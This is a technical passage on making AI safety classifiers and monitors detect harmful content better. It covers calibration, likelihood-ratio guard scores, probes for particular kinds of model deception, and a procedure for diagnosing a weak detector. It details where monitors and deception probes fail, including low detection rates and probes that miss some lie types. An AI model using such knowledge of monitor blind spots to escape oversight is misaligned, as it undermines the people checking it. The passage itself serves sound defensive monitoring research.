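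Training can change which inputs share a score, so it can improve ranking as well as calibration. Studies of the four approaches below mainly report AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve and accuracy, not detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

Because calibration loss and refinement loss reach their lowest points at different times in training, the version of a network with the lowest total loss may not be the one that ranks best. The refine-then-calibrate procedure of Berta and colleagues avoids this:

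1. After each pass over the training data, fit a temperature on separate validation data.
2. Record the log loss after temperature scaling.
3. Keep the version for which this loss is lowest.
4. Apply that version's temperature to its scores.

Berta and colleagues explain the procedure with a linear classifier and two equally common classes whose inputs are normally distributed with the same spread. The classifier has an "expertise level", which equals d′, and a "confidence level", which is the standard deviation of its logits within a class. It is calibrated when the two are equal. Multiplying all its weights by a constant changes its confidence but not its d′, so developers can adjust confidence after training. If the classes are not equally common, the correction also needs an intercept, so a team whose harmful cases are rare should use Platt scaling, which includes one, in the first step.

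The procedure can improve ranking. In experiments on 196 tabular datasets, it often gave higher accuracy and AUROC than stopping training at the lowest ordinary log loss, though results on small or easy datasets were noisy. Any gain in AUROC comes from keeping a better version of the classifier, not from the final temperature. The experiments did not include safety classifiers.

### Rewarding calibrated decisions

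TypeSafe calls Jev's training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that TypeSafe has not published the method. Other developers have built their own versions. In one of them, *SanSi* (2026), the model samples an answer from its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the sampled answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer.

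This reward amounts to training on the Brier loss. Suppose the model puts the chance of harm at s, and y is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not. The answer "harmful" earns y − s, and "harmless" earns (1 − y) − (1 − s), which is s − y. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and its expected push on s is the first reward minus the second:

(y − s) − (s − y) = 2(y − s)

A gradient step on the Brier loss (s − y)² moves s in the same direction by the same amount. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), which answers questions about sound recordings, also uses a reward based on the Brier score. Antunes and colleagues recommend training directly on a proper scoring rule when labels are available, because direct training has the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers.

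Such training can improve ranking because Brier loss includes refinement loss, but ordinary supervised training can do the same. When *SanSi* replaced its supervised loss with the reward, accuracy went from 72.0% to 71.7%.

Jev ranks cases well. With one generic question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886 across 31 benchmarks and 0.872 across the eight with validated labels. Guo and colleagues had no version of Jev without the special training for comparison, so these results don't show that the training improved detection.

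Calibration, the stated aim of the training, was the weaker result. Jev's ECE was only 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but its median ECE on individual benchmarks was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated model on such small samples. Jev's average probability typically differed from a benchmark's base rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled cases raised Jev's median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793 without changing the ranking. But the new threshold lowered F1 by 0.025 on benchmarks with validated labels.

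### Asking which label explains the text

The LLaDA-Guard model of Lek and colleagues changes how a guard computes its score. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", it hides some of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct the hidden words, first with the label "unsafe" and then with "safe":

score = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard's score estimates the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under each of the two labels. If both probabilities were exact, a threshold on the score would give the highest possible detection rate for a given false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. It estimates each probability by hiding 15% of the text and predicting the hidden words, repeating this for three random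 selections. It is trained on 40,000 labelled examples to separate the two labels and to reconstruct text well under the correct one.

Lek and colleagues compared this score with a direct verdict from the same model. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.889 with the verdict and 0.916 with the score, and it rose on each of the five datasets. The change therefore improved ranking as well as calibration. But the comparison favours the new score, because the model had been trained for reconstruction. A fairer test would train a second copy of the model to give verdicts. Even with the new score, LLaDA-Guard ranked cases slightly worse than Qwen3Guard.

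LLaDA-Guard also depends less on the prompt when it judges a response. In the test that paired safe responses with unsafe prompts, its share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 6 percentage points, less than half the smallest rise among the four guards discussed earlier. The shares for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, changed by less than one point, so the reconstruction score is not the only way to reduce dependence on the prompt.

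### Probes for particular kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect particular kinds of deception. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they trained on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, but they varied the instructions to cover 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across 2,000 probes for the model Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of statements explained 2.5%.

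They then compared probes on ten deception datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The 0.797 figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe using the same data they tested it on. When they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also created a new dataset for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of the 16 datasets.

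The largest gain was on a dataset where models lie about facts they know. AUROC rose from 0.374 with the generic probe to 0.697 with a probe for lying under pressure. Just reversing the generic probe's scores would have raised AUROC to 0.626, but an operator would need to know to reverse them for this dataset.

Targeting therefore appears to improve ranking when the type of deception is known, but the probes remain weak. Under the equal-variance normal model, an AUROC of 0.797 corresponds to 12% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5% for an AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contain enough information to separate the cases, though some of it may be specific to each dataset.

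### Estimating what the score leaves out

A team can check whether cases with the same score have different true probabilities, which is the source of grouping loss. It cannot observe the probability for a single case, but it can compare groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues turned this into a lower limit on grouping loss in *Beyond Calibration*:

1. Sort labelled cases into about 15 bins by score.
2. On half of the data, train a small decision tree in each bin to predict the label from other features, such as the classifier's internal activations. The tree divides the bin into regions.
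3. On the other half, measure how often the target is present in each region.
4. Calculate the variance of these frequencies within each bin, and average it over all cases.
5. Subtract the variance expected by chance and the part caused by putting different scores in one bin.

The variance between regions is only part of the variance among cases with the same score, so the result is a lower limit.

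Suppose the tree splits Detector B's 150 high-scoring transcripts into the 50 with a contradiction and the 100 without one. The variance between these two regions is

(50/150) × (0.90 − 0.40)² + (100/150) × (0.15 − 0.40)² = 0.125

This group makes up 15% of all transcripts, so it contributes 0.019, which is all of B's grouping loss. If the tree had split the group by an irrelevant feature, such as length, the estimate would have been close to zero. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the score has used everything in the input. The correction for chance is also necessary, because randomly dividing the 150 transcripts into ten regions would produce an average variance of about 0.014.

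Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on paintings, toys and other unusual depictions of familiar objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs. Isotonic regression calibrated the scores but left the grouping loss in place. In a language model that sorted questions by topic, they detected grouping loss on new topics but not on the topics used in training. A safety team should therefore test for grouping loss on new kinds of traffic as well as on familiar benchmarks.

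### Breaking ties with a finer score

Sometimes the classifier has already computed the information needed to improve detection, but the surrounding software discards it. Guo and colleagues compared Jev's probability for "yes" with a version that kept only its most likely answer to a multiple-choice form of the question. The second version had a lower AUROC on 28 of 30 benchmarks. Rules that converted several of Jev's answers to yes or no before combining them did worse than the best single question on nine of ten benchmarks, by a median of 0.137.

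A moderately fine scale may be enough. On human-labelled responses to harmful requests, rounding Jev's scores to nine levels lowered AUROC only from 0.971 to 0.962. Detection at strict thresholds can worsen more than this small drop suggests. If 3% of harmless cases fall in the top level, an operator with a 1% limit on false alarms can flag only a random third of that level.

To undo the rounding, the operator has to go back to the model's probabilities or obtain another measurement. AUROC will rise only if the finer score orders the tied cases better than chance.

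### Finding the source of a detection problem

A team can use labelled cases from the traffic it monitors and a limit on false alarms to locate its problem. The steps below use Detector B with a limit of 1%.

1. **Threshold.** Find the highest detection rate that the current score allows within the limit. If it is high enough, move the threshold and check the false-alarm rate on new harmless cases. Detector B catches only 6% at this limit, even with random flagging among ties, so its threshold is not the main problem.

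2. **Calibration.** Compare the Brier loss before and after recalibration on cases that did not help fit the map. A large fall means that the probabilities were wrong, which matters if the team uses them to set thresholds from costs or to predict errors. The formulas of Perez-Lebel and colleagues for regret help show whether recalibration is enough or the classifier needs more training. Detector B's Brier loss falls from 0.166 to 0.074, but it still catches 6%.

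3. **Score.** Keep the input the same and try a finer output, a more specific instruction, or a second classifier trained on the input and the existing score. If detection rises on new cases at the same false-alarm rate, the original score was missing usable information. A classifier that also used the contradictions in Detector B's transcripts would catch 46%.

4. **Input.** If nothing works better on the same input, add evidence such as tool logs, activations or a second run, and repeat the comparison. In the Detector B example, nothing else in the transcripts helps, so going beyond 46% requires new evidence. With real data, failed attempts do not prove that the input lacks the information, but it is a strong sign if experts who read the same input cannot tell the cases apart either. The team should also check the labels. In four of the benchmarks used to test Jev, the labels depended on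 consequences that the input did not show.
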